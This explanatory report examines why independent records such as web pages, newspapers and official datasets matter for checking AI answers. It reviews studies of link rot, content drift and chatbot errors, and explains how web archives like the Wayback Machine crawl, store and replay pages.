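# Keeping Independent Records of Human Knowledge in the Age of AI

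## What an independent record is, and four ways to lose one

Independent records are documents, datasets and web pages that people can use to check an AI system's claim without relying on that system. Examples include newspapers, court files, laboratory reports and census tables. Libraries and archives have kept such records for centuries, and in recent decades a growing share has appeared only on the web.

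AI has changed how people reach these records. A chatbot such as ChatGPT answers a question in its own words, and the person asking may never open the page behind the answer. About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew Research Center survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Search engines also show AI-written summaries to people who did not seek them out, and 60% of Americans report reading these summaries, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). The systems that write these answers learned from records that people made, and many search such records again each time they answer. If the records disappear, the systems lose their source material, and readers can no longer use the records to catch the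 systems' mistakes.

### A town's water test

In an invented example, a town named Tarn Hollow tested the tap water of 60 homes in March 2021, found lead in 4 of them, and posted the result on its website. A volunteer then added a sentence to the town's Wikipedia article, "Tests in March 2021 found lead in the tap water of 4 of 60 homes", with a footnote linking to the town's page. Some years later, someone thinking of buying a house there asked a chatbot about the water, and the chatbot repeated the sentence.

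To check it, the buyer needs the source, meaning the town's own page rather than a paraphrase. The buyer also needs the date, because a result from 2021 is weak evidence about pipes the town may have replaced since. The buyer needs to know the number's origin, including who took the samples, which laboratory measured them, and whether the number came from a measurement at all. Finally, the buyer needs a way to reach the page, such as a working link, a saved copy or a paper file at the town hall.

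The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of a 2026 New York Times article, describes a case in which a source's date and origin decided which answer was right. Google's AI summary said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 and linked to three pages: a Facebook post by Marley's daughter that didn't give an opening date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia article that gave both 1986 and 1987. A report in Jamaica's Daily Gleaner, printed the day after the museum opened on 11 May 1986, settled the question.

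Archivists have long disagreed about what counts as a record. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists defines it as stored information that serves as "an extension of human memory" or supports accountability, and a passage collected there adds that data become a record only when content, context and structure come together. The narrower definition in US federal law covers only material that a federal agency makes or receives, which would exclude Tarn Hollow's page. For checking AI answers, it is enough to define a record as a document, dataset or page, with a date and an origin, that a reader can consult to check a claim. The figure "4 of 60" on an undated scrap of paper of unknown origin is not a record, even if it is correct.

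Wikipedia's verifiability policy rests on a similar idea. An editor who adds a disputed claim must cite a reliable published source that directly supports it, so that readers can check the claim. The source can be hard to get, such as a book held by only a few libraries or an article behind a paywall. AI answers often do not send readers to the right place in the first place. When the States United Democracy Center, a US group that works on elections, asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions, the answers directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

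### Where the chatbot's sentence comes from

A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. During the main stage of training, the model predicts the next word in passage after passage, and a training program adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever it predicts badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of examples in the billions or trillions. Training produces a very large set of numbers, not a library of pages the model can look things up in, so the model on its own generally cannot show a reader where a sentence came from.

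OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains errors partly by the fact that nobody marks the training sentences as true or false. A model with enough text learns to spell because spelling follows regular patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. If it hasn't learned the date, it can still produce a plausible one. When asked, a widely used chatbot confidently gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers on the project. OpenAI argues that tests make the problem worse because most give no credit for "I don't know" but full marks for a lucky guess.

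A theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* gives a rate for such inventions. It applies to models whose probabilities match the training text well, and to arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the text could predict. For these facts, the chance of a false statement is close to the share that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of all town water results occur there only once, the model will make up a water result roughly a fifth of the time, even if the text contains no errors. Later stages of training can lower this rate, so it doesn't describe a finished chatbot. But it explains why models do badly on small towns like Tarn Hollow, whose result was on only one page before the Wikipedia volunteer came along.

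Retrieval is the main remedy. An AI system with retrieval searches for documents, often on the web, and uses them to write its answer. This gives the system facts newer than its training text, and usually some links that a reader can follow, but the answer may not match the documents. Google's summary once linked to the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma among its members, but said there was no record of his induction.

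*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a test of how often the sources cited in Google's AI summaries support the answers. The AI company Oumi ran the test for the New York Times. It typed short factual questions into Google and compared each summary with the correct answer and with the passages cited. Of 1,609 summaries from early 2026, 91% had the right answer, but only 39% were both right and fully supported by their sources. The 39% figure is probably too low, because Oumi checked only the passage each link pointed to, not the rest of the page, and failed a summary for a single unsupported detail. Other AI models did most of the judging, with people checking a small sample. Google objects that the questions contain errors and do not resemble real searches. Even allowing for these problems, many correct answers came without sources that fully confirmed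 them.

The election test by de la Fuente and colleagues is closer to the water question, because it also covered local official facts that change. In June 2026 they asked six chatbots, all with web search on, about voting rules in ten US states. Of the answers to ordinary voter questions in English, 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated, and 16% left out something a voter would need. The researchers had picked states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the rates elsewhere may well be lower. Before scoring anything, they wrote out the correct answers from the websites of state and local election authorities. Without those pages, they could have seen that the chatbots sometimes disagreed, but they could not have measured how often the answers were wrong.

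### Two senses of "independent"

The official election pages could be used to check the chatbots because they did not come from the chatbots. An independent record is one that the AI system being checked did not produce, that nobody copied from its output, and that a person can read without going through an AI system. Tarn Hollow's page qualifies, and so does the Wikipedia sentence, as long as the volunteer read the town's page and did not ask a chatbot. The chatbot's agreement with Wikipedia adds no evidence, because the chatbot took its sentence from Wikipedia. Asking a second chatbot may also add little, since models that learned from much the same text can share a mistake.

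The other sense of independence concerns copies. Suppose the town keeps the results page, a PDF of the laboratory report and a backup of both on one rented server. If the town misses a payment, it could lose all three. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event destroys or corrupts several copies. A copy at the state health department and a printout in the county library would be independent of the server in this sense, because no single unpaid bill, fire or lawsuit is likely to affect all three places.

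A record can be durable without being good evidence, or the reverse. If ten websites reprint a chatbot's answer, it will survive almost any accident, but the copies are useless as evidence. The laboratory's only paper report is excellent evidence, but a flooded basement could destroy it. An independent record can also be wrong, since the laboratory may have mixed up its samples. Even then, the buyer can examine the report and question the laboratory.

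### Four kinds of loss

The record behind the Tarn Hollow sentence can fail the buyer in four ways. The page can disappear, websites can block archives, people can stop writing records, and machine-written text can mix with the records people did write. All four problems predate chatbots, but AI contributes much more to some than to others.

Say the town hires a new company to rebuild its website in 2024. The old addresses stop working, and the buyer who clicks on Wikipedia's footnote gets an error message. This is link rot. In content drift, the address still works but the page has changed. If the town has posted its 2024 results over the old ones, the buyer reads "0 of 60" where Wikipedia has "4 of 60" and can't tell whether the volunteer misread the page or the town replaced it. Pages have vanished and changed since the web began, at rates that researchers have measured, and AI is not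 the main reason. But chatbots make the loss harder to notice, because a chatbot goes on giving the 2021 figure when the footnote would lead to an error message.

The usual protection is a web archive, a collection of dated copies of web pages. The best known is the nonprofit Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. A program called a crawler visits web pages automatically and saves a copy, called a capture, of each page it reaches. With a capture from April 2021, the buyer could read the town's page as the volunteer saw it, but archives save only part of the web.

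Now suppose the local newspaper also covered the test, with the laboratory's report in hand, and its owner blocks the archive's crawler. The block does no visible harm until the newspaper closes or quietly rewrites the article, when nobody outside the company has a copy. Newspapers can keep their own archives, but Fortune (2026) points out that a third party's copy is what holds them to account when they revise a published story. According to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, anyone who looks up the address of the Des Moines Register, an Iowa newspaper, in the Wayback Machine already gets the reply "This URL has been excluded".

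Website owners could always block crawlers, but the recent wave of blocking is a reaction to AI. Fortune reports that 241 sites block the Internet Archive's crawler, out of fear that AI companies will collect their articles from the archive instead of paying for them. By June 2026, more than 340 US local news sites were limiting the archive's access, Techdirt reported from an analysis by Nieman Lab, which covers the news business. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that the archive builds no commercial AI and that publishers are erasing history over a dispute the archive has no part in. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, described the blocking in a Nieman Lab newsletter as both terrible and rational. Either way, AI causes this loss indirectly, by leading worried publishers to restrict the archive.

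In the third kind of loss, nobody makes a record, so there is nothing to archive. Tarn Hollow stops publishing its results, the newspaper has laid off the reporter who used to ask for them, and the Wikipedia volunteer has moved on. When the buyer asks about the water in 2026, the chatbot can give the 2021 figure or make one up, and no page exists that would show the error. A lost page may turn up on an old hard drive, but nobody can sample a past year's tap water. This problem is also old. Techdirt notes that many of the places whose newspapers now block the archive were already "news deserts", with little real local reporting left. AI may be making it worse by answering questions that would once have led readers to the writers' own pages. Webb mentions a study in which visits to media sites fell by more than half between early 2024 and early 2026, as Google's summaries spread. The timing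 is consistent with the summaries causing the drop but doesn't prove that they did.

Text written by a language model damages the record by adding errors to it. Imagine that a company uses a model to write a "water quality guide" for every town in the country, and the Tarn Hollow guide wrongly lists lead in 14 of 60 homes. A new Wikipedia editor takes the guide for the better source and changes the article to match. The chatbot now retrieves both the guide and the article and answers "14 of 60" with two links that agree. The town's page may still be online with the correct figure, but nobody reads it.

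People were copying one another's errors in circles well before language models. Wikipedia's verifiability policy forbids citing Wikipedia itself, sites that mirror it, or publications that rely on it, because such a citation leads back to Wikipedia. People can also plant falsehoods without a machine. According to the Miami Herald, BBC podcast host Thomas Germain wrote a blog post ranking himself first in a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place, and a day later Google was presenting him as a noted competitor. Language models make falsehoods easier to produce. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes polished but unreliable text as now trivial to produce, including summaries of sources that may not exist. Germain had to write his post by hand, while the imaginary guide company can cover every town in the country by tomorrow.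 A dated capture of Tarn Hollow's own page from April 2021 would still settle the dispute between 4 and 14, provided that the archive's crawler reached the page before it changed and that nobody had blocked the crawler.

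## How often web pages disappear or change

Whether an archive's crawler would have reached Tarn Hollow's results page in time depends on how long such pages last. Researchers have measured this since the late 1990s, with widely different results. By one well-known count, 38% of the pages online in 2013 had disappeared ten years later. Another estimate gives web pages a half-life of about two years, meaning that half of a group of pages disappears in that time and almost none would remain after ten. Much of the difference comes from how the researchers chose their pages and what they counted as gone.

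### What counts as a dead link

A link-rot study starts with a list of web addresses. A program requests each one, and the server (the computer that hosts the site) replies with a three-digit status code. A 200 means success, 404 means the server found no page at that address, and 403 means it refuses to show the page. Sometimes no server replies, often because the owner let the site's name expire and the internet's directory of names no longer lists it. The researcher decides which outcomes count as dead links and calculates their share of the list.

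A study that counts every refused request as a dead page will report too many dead pages, possibly by a lot, because many sites refuse automated programs but would show the same page to a person. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 4,795 addresses that AI systems had cited in answers to experts' questions, and 25.7% returned a refusal code. Across the whole study, which also covered popular websites, a program running a full browser got a success code for 43.5% of the pages that had refused a simpler program.

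A dead page can also be counted as live, because some servers send an error page with the success code 200, known as a soft 404. Zhang tested some 1,500 websites by requesting pages that could not exist, at addresses made of random characters. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned the success code, some with an error message and others with their home page. Among the addresses that AI systems had cited, 11.8% were dead by status code alone, and 16.0% were dead when Zhang also counted pages that returned the success code but held an error message, different content or a placeholder. An AI model sorted the responses, and a check on a sample suggested that it flagged too many as unusable, so the true figure may lie between the two.

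### The Pew study

The 38% comes from *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a Pew Research Center report. The team drew just under a million addresses from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected copies of web pages since 2008, taking about 91,000 from each year between 2013 and 2023. Common Crawl had saved every one of these pages, so they had all existed. In October and early November 2023, the team requested each address.

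The study counted a page as dead only if the site's name was missing from the internet's directory or the server returned one of nine codes, including 404, 410 ("gone") and 503 ("service unavailable"). It counted a page as alive if the server refused the request, returned a soft 404 or, in most cases, took too long to answer. A 503 can be a temporary fault, but overall the rule tends to undercount dead pages.

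Even so, 25% of the pages were gone, including 16% that were missing from sites that still worked and 9% whose whole site had vanished. Older pages were more likely to be gone, with 38% of those collected in 2013 missing, compared with 8% of those collected earlier in 2023.

Pew also followed the links on pages that were still online in spring 2023. On US government pages, 6% of links were dead, and 21% of pages had at least one dead link. City governments, which would include Tarn Hollow's, did worst. On news sites, 5% of links to other websites were dead and 23% of pages had at least one, with little difference between the most and least visited sites. The true shares of pages with a dead link are probably higher, because Pew followed only a tenth of the links on each government page and half of those on each news page. On English Wikipedia, Pew tested every outside link in the reference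 lists of about 50,000 articles. Of these links, 11% were dead, and 54% of the articles had at least one dead link. *MegaWika 2* (2025), a project that downloads the sources Wikipedia cites, also encountered dead links, as well as "not found" pages that servers returned with success codes.

### The two-year half-life

In *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), from Old Dominion University in Virginia and the Internet Archive, tested 27.3 million addresses that the archive's Wayback Machine had first captured between 1996 and 2021. When they requested the addresses again in 2023, only 35.3% led to a working page. Fewer than half of those worked at the original address, and the rest redirected, meaning the server sent the visitor to another address. A redirect to a working page may not lead to the original content. For example, 489 of the addresses led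 to the same YouTube video, a prank known as rickrolling.

The team then estimated how long pages last with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. At each age, the standard method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, takes the pages still online just before, finds the share that survive, and multiplies this by the shares for all earlier ages. The product estimates the chance that a page lasts that long, and the half-life is the age at which this chance falls to 50%. The calculation includes pages still online when the study ends because, although nobody knows when they will disappear, each one is evidence of survival up to the age it has reached.

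The Old Dominion curve gave a half-life of about two years overall, nine years for home pages and one year for pages deeper inside a site. The team ran it only on 7.4 million addresses that had already died, after setting aside those with a single capture or no successful one. Leaving out the surviving pages makes the half-life much shorter. Suppose that, of ten pages watched for ten years, one disappears at the end of each of the first five years and the other five survive. The median lifespan of the dead pages is three years, but it takes five years for half of the ten to disappear.

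The two-year figure therefore means that half of the pages that died did so within about two years of their first capture. It can't mean that half of all pages did, because the team found that nearly half of the addresses first captured between 1996 and 2000 still worked in 2023. A two-year half-life would have left fewer than one in 2,000 working after 23 years. Many of these early addresses were home pages, but even a nine-year half-life would have left only about a sixth.

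Leaving out survivors also distorts the trend over time. A poster from the project, also titled *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, six or seven years for the early 2000s, and between six months and three years for 2003 to 2021. A half-life calculated from dead pages alone has to be short for recent years, because a page first captured in 2020 and dead by 2023 lasted three years at most. Lifespans may also have shortened, but this calculation can't show whether they have.

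### Why the figures disagree

If pages disappear at a constant rate, the share left after *t* years is (1/2) raised to the power *t*/*h*, where *h* is the half-life. With a half-life of two years, the share left after ten years is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32, about 3%. Pew found 62% left after ten years. Setting 0.62 equal to (1/2) raised to the power 10/*h* and solving gives

*h* = 10 × ln 2 / (−ln 0.62) = 6.93 / 0.478 ≈ 14.5 years.

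The two half-lives therefore differ by a factor of seven. Leaving out the survivors accounts for part of that, but a single half-life is also a poor summary of the Pew data. The same formula, applied to other years of Pew's sample, gives a different answer each time:

| Year Common Crawl saved the page | Age in 2023, in whole years | Gone by late 2023 | Half-life at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
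| 2022 | 1 | 15% | 4.3 years |
| 2020 | 3 | 27% | 6.6 years |
| 2018 | 5 | 31% | 9.3 years |
| 2016 | 7 | 30% | 13.6 years |
| 2013 | 10 | 38% | 14.5 years |

The last column rises because pages disappear fastest early on. 15% are gone after about a year, and only another 23 percentage points disappear over the next nine years. If pages disappeared at a constant rate, the column would stay level. The exact values mean little because each year is a separate sample and the mix of pages varies (26% of the 2017 pages had gone, but 32% of the 2019 ones). The upward trend is still clear.

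The rate at which pages disappear can fall as a collection ages, even if no page becomes more durable. If half the pages in a collection had a half-life of one year and the other half nine years, half of the collection would be gone after two and a half years. If it kept halving at that pace, 6% would be left after ten years. Instead, 23% would be left, nearly all of them longer-lived pages, because the short-lived ones disappear first. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* reports an early example in its 2009 review of older work. The librarian Wallace Koehler followed a random set of pages, estimated a half-life of about two years, and saw the losses level off once about two-thirds had gone.

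Because pages become less likely to disappear as they age, it also matters when a study starts counting. Old Dominion counted from a page's first capture. Pew counted from the year in which Common Crawl happened to save it, and a page saved in 2013 might have been online since 2005. Such a page had already survived the years when it was most likely to disappear, so Pew's sample would appear to last longer even if both teams had studied the same web.

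The studies disagree even when their results aren't converted to half-lives. Old Dominion found that 60% of the addresses the Wayback Machine first captured between 2012 and 2021 were dead by late 2023, while the highest share for any year in Pew's sample was 38%. The definition of dead probably matters a lot, because Old Dominion counted refusals and servers that timed out as dead and Pew mostly counted them as alive. Old Dominion also had to decide how to count 3.5 million addresses that redirected to a different address, not just another spelling of the same one. Counting all of them as dead would lower the share counted as alive, 35%, by up to 13 points.

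Neither sample represents the whole web. In *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) doubt that an unbiased sample can exist. A few popular sites made up nearly half of the index they drew on, so they reduced those sites' share. They also removed most of the sites that had only one address in the sample, and added home pages to fill out the early years. These choices are all reasonable, but they affect the results.

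The share of links a study finds dead depends heavily on which links it checks. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, by John Bowers, Clare Stanton and Jonathan Zittrain in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports on a Harvard Law School team's check of links in New York Times articles that pointed to specific pages. A quarter of the links were dead, including 6% of those from 2018, 43% of those from 2008 and 72% of those from 1998. Losses show less sign of slowing with age among these links than among Pew's pages, since the 1998 links imply a slightly shorter half-life than the 2008 ones. The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), by Sawood Alam, found 40% dead in a fresh sample of 88,000 links from the newspaper's 2013 pages. That is close to Pew's figure for the same year, although Alam counted every link that returned an error code as dead.

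The share of dead links varies widely among other recent lists. *Where did the old web go?* (2026), by the link-shortening service 0.mk, checked 655,178 links that its users, mostly in Macedonia, had shortened between 2009 and 2014. It found that 76.7% no longer loaded, though this includes some sites that refused requests from the program checking the links. In a UK register of research software, 74% of entries listed a web address in 2025 but only 55% listed a working one, according to *Tracking research software outputs in the UK* (2025). By contrast, *Measuring data rot* (Briney, 2024) found that only 5.4% of 2,166 links to research data from one university were dead. Among these links, 5.9% of plain web addresses and 1.7% of DOIs had failed. A DOI is a permanent identifier that whoever holds the document can point to a new address when the document moves.

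### Pages that stay online and change

A success code can't reveal content drift, because a changed page still loads. To measure drift, a researcher needs to know what the page used to contain, and the web doesn't keep old versions. The researcher also has to decide how much change counts as drift.

The most thorough attempt to measure how often web pages disappear or change covers pages that scientific articles cite, such as project sites, software and blogs. In *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014), Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues gathered over a million references to such pages from 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012. They concluded that one in five articles had references whose original context readers could no longer recover. Among articles that cited web pages, the share was seven in ten.

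Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016), in *Scholarly Context Adrift*, used the same references to measure drift. For each one, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy before the article appeared and the first copy after it. If the text of the two copies matched perfectly on four measures of similarity, they assumed that the article's author had seen the same text. About 30% of the references met this test. In August 2015 they compared those copies with the live pages that still existed, and 76% of these pages had changed.

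That 76% includes pages with any difference in the text, however small. When the team also accepted pages that scored above 80 out of 100 for similarity, about 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 were still close to the original. Many of the most cited addresses were home pages, such as that of the R programming language, where a new announcement does little harm to the citing article. The method therefore measures how often text changes well, but it is a poor measure of how often a citation stops supporting its claim.

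The New York Times study came closer to answering that second question. Reviewers opened 4,500 links that still worked and judged whether the pages contained the information the article had relied on. It was missing from 13% of them. The share ranged from 4% for links in 2019 articles to 25% for links in 2009 articles. One link in a 2008 article had originally led to a New York City Council member's page, but by the time of the study it led to the page of whoever then held the seat.

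Soft 404s, which are error pages that return a success code, can easily be mistaken for drift. In Zhang's test, an AI model compared each claim with the passage that had supported it in 2023 and with the live page in October 2026. When Zhang treated every success code as a real page, 21.9% of the pages that had once supported a claim seemed to have drifted. Most of these were error pages, checks for robots or nearly empty pages, and without them the figure was 5.8%. The pages had only three years to change, and the AI model will have made some mistakes.

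Checking pages by hand can also reveal much more loss than checking status codes. *Perma* (2014), by Zittrain and colleagues at Harvard, collected all 555 web links in US Supreme Court opinions since 1996. Judged by status code, 353 of them (64%) worked. Research assistants read those 353 pages and found the cited material in only 277, half of the original 555. The Court now tries to save a PDF of the online material it cites, according to its *Online Sources Cited in Opinions*.

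The Harvard team also reported that only 27% to 34% of the links in three law journals still led to the cited material, but its own tables suggest that this is too low. Between 60% and 67% of the links in each journal returned a success code, and the assistants found the cited material behind 64% to 68% of the successful links they opened. Together, these rates imply that 38% to 45% of all links still led to the cited material. The assistants' sample included a set minimum of links for each status code, so it probably overrepresented dead links.

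Jones and colleagues point out that a changed page can do more harm than a dead link. Readers who follow a dead link see an error message, but they have no reason to suspect that a page has changed.

### Moved pages and pages not worth keeping

A page whose address no longer works may still exist elsewhere on the web. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* cites a study from 2000 in which between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers, depending on the year, no longer worked. After a partly manual search of the web, the researchers found all but 3%. As a reader commented on the DSHR's Blog post *Pew Research on Link Rot* (2024), nobody would call a paper document lost because it had moved.

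Pages that move can still be hard to find. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia moved its documents from a United Nations website to its own site in 2001. Links to single documents then led to the tribunal's home page, and readers had to search for the right one. Other pages disappear only temporarily. Thousands of US government pages went offline during the shutdown of late 2013, and of nearly 5 million Twitter posts that Pew tracked in 2023, 6% disappeared and later returned.

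Web archives hold copies of many dead pages, including those at more than half of the dead addresses in Pew's full set of 5.4 million. On DSHR's Blog, David Rosenthal faulted Pew for leaving archives out and for presenting as news a problem that researchers had measured for more than twenty years.

Not every lost page was worth keeping. A random sample gives a sold-out product listing the same weight as a town's water results, so the loss rate doesn't show which kind of page disappeared. Samples of cited pages partly avoid this problem, because someone thought each page worth citing, but their loss rates are not reliably lower. Sites built to keep documents also close. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026) counts 824 dead repositories, the sites where universities and other institutions store research. In the collection that Jones and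 colleagues studied, 18% of the web references had neither a working page nor an archived copy that provably matched what the author had read.

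## How web archives copy pages, and how much they save

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the largest web archive, passed one trillion saved pages in October 2025 and captures about 800 million more every day, according to Edwards (2026), who manages the archive's infrastructure. But it has no copy of many pages that have disappeared from the web.

### From a web address to a stored copy

A crawler starts with a list of addresses. It saves each page and adds the links on that page to the list. If a crawl began from a state government's list of towns, it would reach Tarn Hollow's home page after one link, the town's page about water after two, and the lead results after three.

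Some sites generate endless addresses, as when every page of a calendar links to the next month, so the people who run crawls set limits. *Software and Processes*, from the University of North Texas Libraries, lists several, including a maximum number of links from the starting page. With a maximum of two, the crawl would stop at Tarn Hollow's water page and never save the results.

The Wayback Machine draws on hundreds of crawls every day, according to Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine General Information*. It also takes new addresses from the news databases Media Cloud and GDELT, from Wikipedia's public feed of edits and, more recently, from IndexNow, a service that websites use to announce new or changed pages.

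Saving one page takes many requests, because the crawler needs every image, style sheet and script that the page uses. *The Annual Wikiconference North America Update* (Graham, 2023), a set of slides by the director of the Wayback Machine, counts these files for one CNN page on 17 June 2021. The page used 338 files and linked to 174 other pages, which used 30,746 more. Saving all of these pages and files meant saving 31,259 addresses.

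Crawlers also differ in whether they run a page's scripts. Heritrix, the Internet Archive's free crawler, downloads a page's files without opening the page in a browser. Browsertrix opens each page in a browser and runs its scripts, which gives a more complete copy of a complicated site. The North Texas librarians use Heritrix for broad crawls and Browsertrix for smaller ones.

The crawler writes what it receives into a WARC (Web ARChive) file. The format has been an open international standard since 2009, as Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats* notes, so one archive's software can read another's files. *The WARC Format 1.0*, from the International Internet Preservation Consortium, whose members include national libraries and the Internet Archive, defines the file as a sequence of entries. Each begins with a few lines of plain text that give an identifier, the entry's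 type and length, and the time the capture began, to the second. An entry for a web page also gives the address, followed by the server's full reply, including the status code. The entry for Tarn Hollow's page might give 09:30:05 on 12 April 2021, the town's address, the code 200 and the page itself. The time is when the crawler asked for the page, and the town may have written the text much earlier.

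An entry can also include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, which changes if the file changes. If the crawler comes back in May and gets a page with the same hash, it can write a brief entry that refers to the April copy. This saves space and still leaves evidence that the town's figure was the same in both months. When a file is too large or arrives too slowly, the crawler can save only part of it and mark the entry as incomplete.

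### Finding and rebuilding an old page

An archive needs an index to find one capture among all these files. Each line of the Wayback Machine's index gives the address, date, file type, status code, hash and length of one capture. The address comes first, with the parts of the site's name in reverse order, so all the pages of one site are listed together.

This index had 1.75 trillion lines, covering images and scripts as well as pages, when Garg and colleagues drew their sample from it. Searching it line by line would take too long, so the archive also keeps a list of every 6,000th line, about 292 million entries. The software finds the right place in this shorter list by repeatedly halving the search range, which takes about 28 steps, and then reads a single block of 6,000 lines from the index.

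An index sorted by address is little help to a reader who doesn't know the address. The Wayback Machine's word search finds only home pages, mostly by the wording of links to them, according to Internet Archive's *Using the Wayback Machine*. If Wikipedia's footnote said only "town website, 2021", the house buyer couldn't find the page by searching the archive for "Tarn Hollow" and "lead". Researchers can search inside pages if they have the WARC files. *Searching and Exploring the Archived Web with SolrWayback* (Johnston, 2026) teaches historians to do this on their own computers, using a small part of a collection of US government websites that archivists save at the end of each presidency.

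When a reader opens a capture, replay software rebuilds the page, mainly by changing its addresses so that they lead to the archive. Webrecorder's *Rewriter*, the manual for one widely used replay program, shows how the software puts the archive's address and the capture date in front of each original address. Without this step, the browser would fetch today's images from the town's website and place them in a page from 2021. Scripts are harder to handle because they can assemble addresses while they run, so the software intercepts some of what they do in the reader's browser. Berlin, Kelly and colleagues, in *To Re-experience the Web*, tested this approach on 577 captures. The number of requests that the Wayback Machine's security rules blocked fell by 87.5%, and some captures replayed for the first time. A capture that looks broken may therefore be intact in the WARC file.

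A rebuilt page can include images captured on a different day than its text. If Tarn Hollow had posted its results as a picture, the buyer might see the 2024 picture in a page from 2021. Links can also lead to a different date. If the Wayback Machine has no copy of the linked page from the same day, it opens the copy closest in date, and if it has no copy at all, it looks for the page on the live web. Each archived address, including an image's, contains the capture date and time as 14 digits, from year to second. The Internet Archive advises readers on its help page to check this date.

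Readers also need to be able to reach the archive. In September 2026, Graham apologised because the Wayback Machine's defences against floods of automated requests were sometimes blocking real people, according to *Wayback Machine 429* (Sakis, 2026). Some readers got error 429, "too many requests", after a single click.

### Broad crawls and captures on request

Common Crawl, the nonprofit from which Pew took its sample, also makes broad crawls. It publishes everything it collects as open data and has gathered more than 300 billion pages in over 100 separate crawls, according to *Common Crawl archive search*, the website of Crawlback's search tool. Common Crawl samples the web and does not try to save every page or every change. A reader who looks up an address gets the page's HTML (its text and layout instructions), not a rebuilt page with pictures. Each crawl has its own index, so the course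 page *Wayback Machine & Common Crawl* (2026) advises anyone who finds nothing in one crawl to try another. This can be worthwhile because Common Crawl has some captures that the Wayback Machine lacks.

Depending on its list and limits, a broad crawl may reach a page long after someone cites it, or never. Anyone can instead request a capture with Save Page Now, which the Wayback Machine introduced in 2013. The user enters an address and gets a permanent link to a fresh copy. The Tarn Hollow volunteer could have used it while writing the footnote. It saves one page once and does not add the address to later crawls, so it would have kept "4 of 60" but not the results the town posted afterwards.

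Perma.cc does the same job for citations. Harvard's law library developed it in response to the dead links that Zittrain and colleagues found in court opinions and law journals. An author submits a web address, and the service stores a copy of the page and provides a short link to cite. Johnston's lesson, published on 4 December 2026, cites a setup guide this way. The library's programmers have also worked on displaying captures without a special server. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Opportunities and challenges of client-side playback* (2022) describes software that replays captures entirely in the reader's browser. Any website can then show an archived page, but the browser has to do all the processing.

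A capture on request preserves the page as the author saw it, or nearly so, which is what a reader checking the citation needs, but it covers only pages that somebody thought to save. Broad crawls save pages that nobody has cited yet, though the copies may not come from the year the author saw the page.

### How many dead pages the Wayback Machine saved

Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses combines its general sample with addresses from news sites, government sites and Wikipedia references. In April 2026 the Internet Archive reported which of them the Wayback Machine held. Sawood Alam, who leads research on the Wayback Machine, sorted the addresses into four categories by whether the page still worked and whether the archive had a capture.

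| Category | Page on the live web | Capture in the Wayback Machine | Share of all addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Works | Yes | 56% |
| Endangered | Works | No | 18% |
| Rescued | Dead | Yes | 16% |
| Vanished | Dead | No | about 10% |

The Wayback Machine thus had captures for 72% of the addresses. It lacked one for 18 of every 74 pages that still worked, or about a quarter, and if those pages disappear tomorrow, this archive can't replace them. The dead pages add up to 26% of the addresses, so the share of dead pages rescued is

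16 / (16 + 10) ≈ 62%.

The Internet Archive's summary puts this share at roughly 15%, but rescued pages make up close to 15% of all addresses, live and dead.

The 62% rescue rate is an average of very different groups. In the general sample, 27% of the pages were dead, and the archive had rescued about half of those (13% of the sample). Subtracting that sample from the total leaves a rate of about 65% for the news, government and Wikipedia addresses. Crawlers probably find these addresses more easily, and the archive deliberately saves pages that Wikipedia cites. Of the general pages from 2013, 38% were dead and the archive had rescued only about 38% of those, so nearly a quarter of all the 2013 pages were gone from both the live web and the Wayback Machine.

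Even the general sample overstates how often archives rescue dead pages. Pew took that sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has loaded Common Crawl's data from recent years into the Wayback Machine, so nearly every dead page from 2021 to 2023 counts as rescued. Pages from those years make up around 15% of the sample's dead pages, if the loss rate for 2021 lay between those for 2020 and 2022. Without them, the rescue rate drops from about half to roughly 40%, close to the figure for 2013. A page that Common Crawl never visited, as Tarn Hollow's might be, would probably have an even lower chance of rescue.

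Alam relied on status codes and did not read the captures, so an archived error page with a success code could count as a rescue, as could a good copy from the wrong date. If the Wayback Machine had saved Tarn Hollow's address only in 2019, the page would count as rescued, but the buyer would not find the 2021 results there. The count could also have missed some rescues, because Alam did not search the smaller web archives, which hold some pages that the Wayback Machine lacks.

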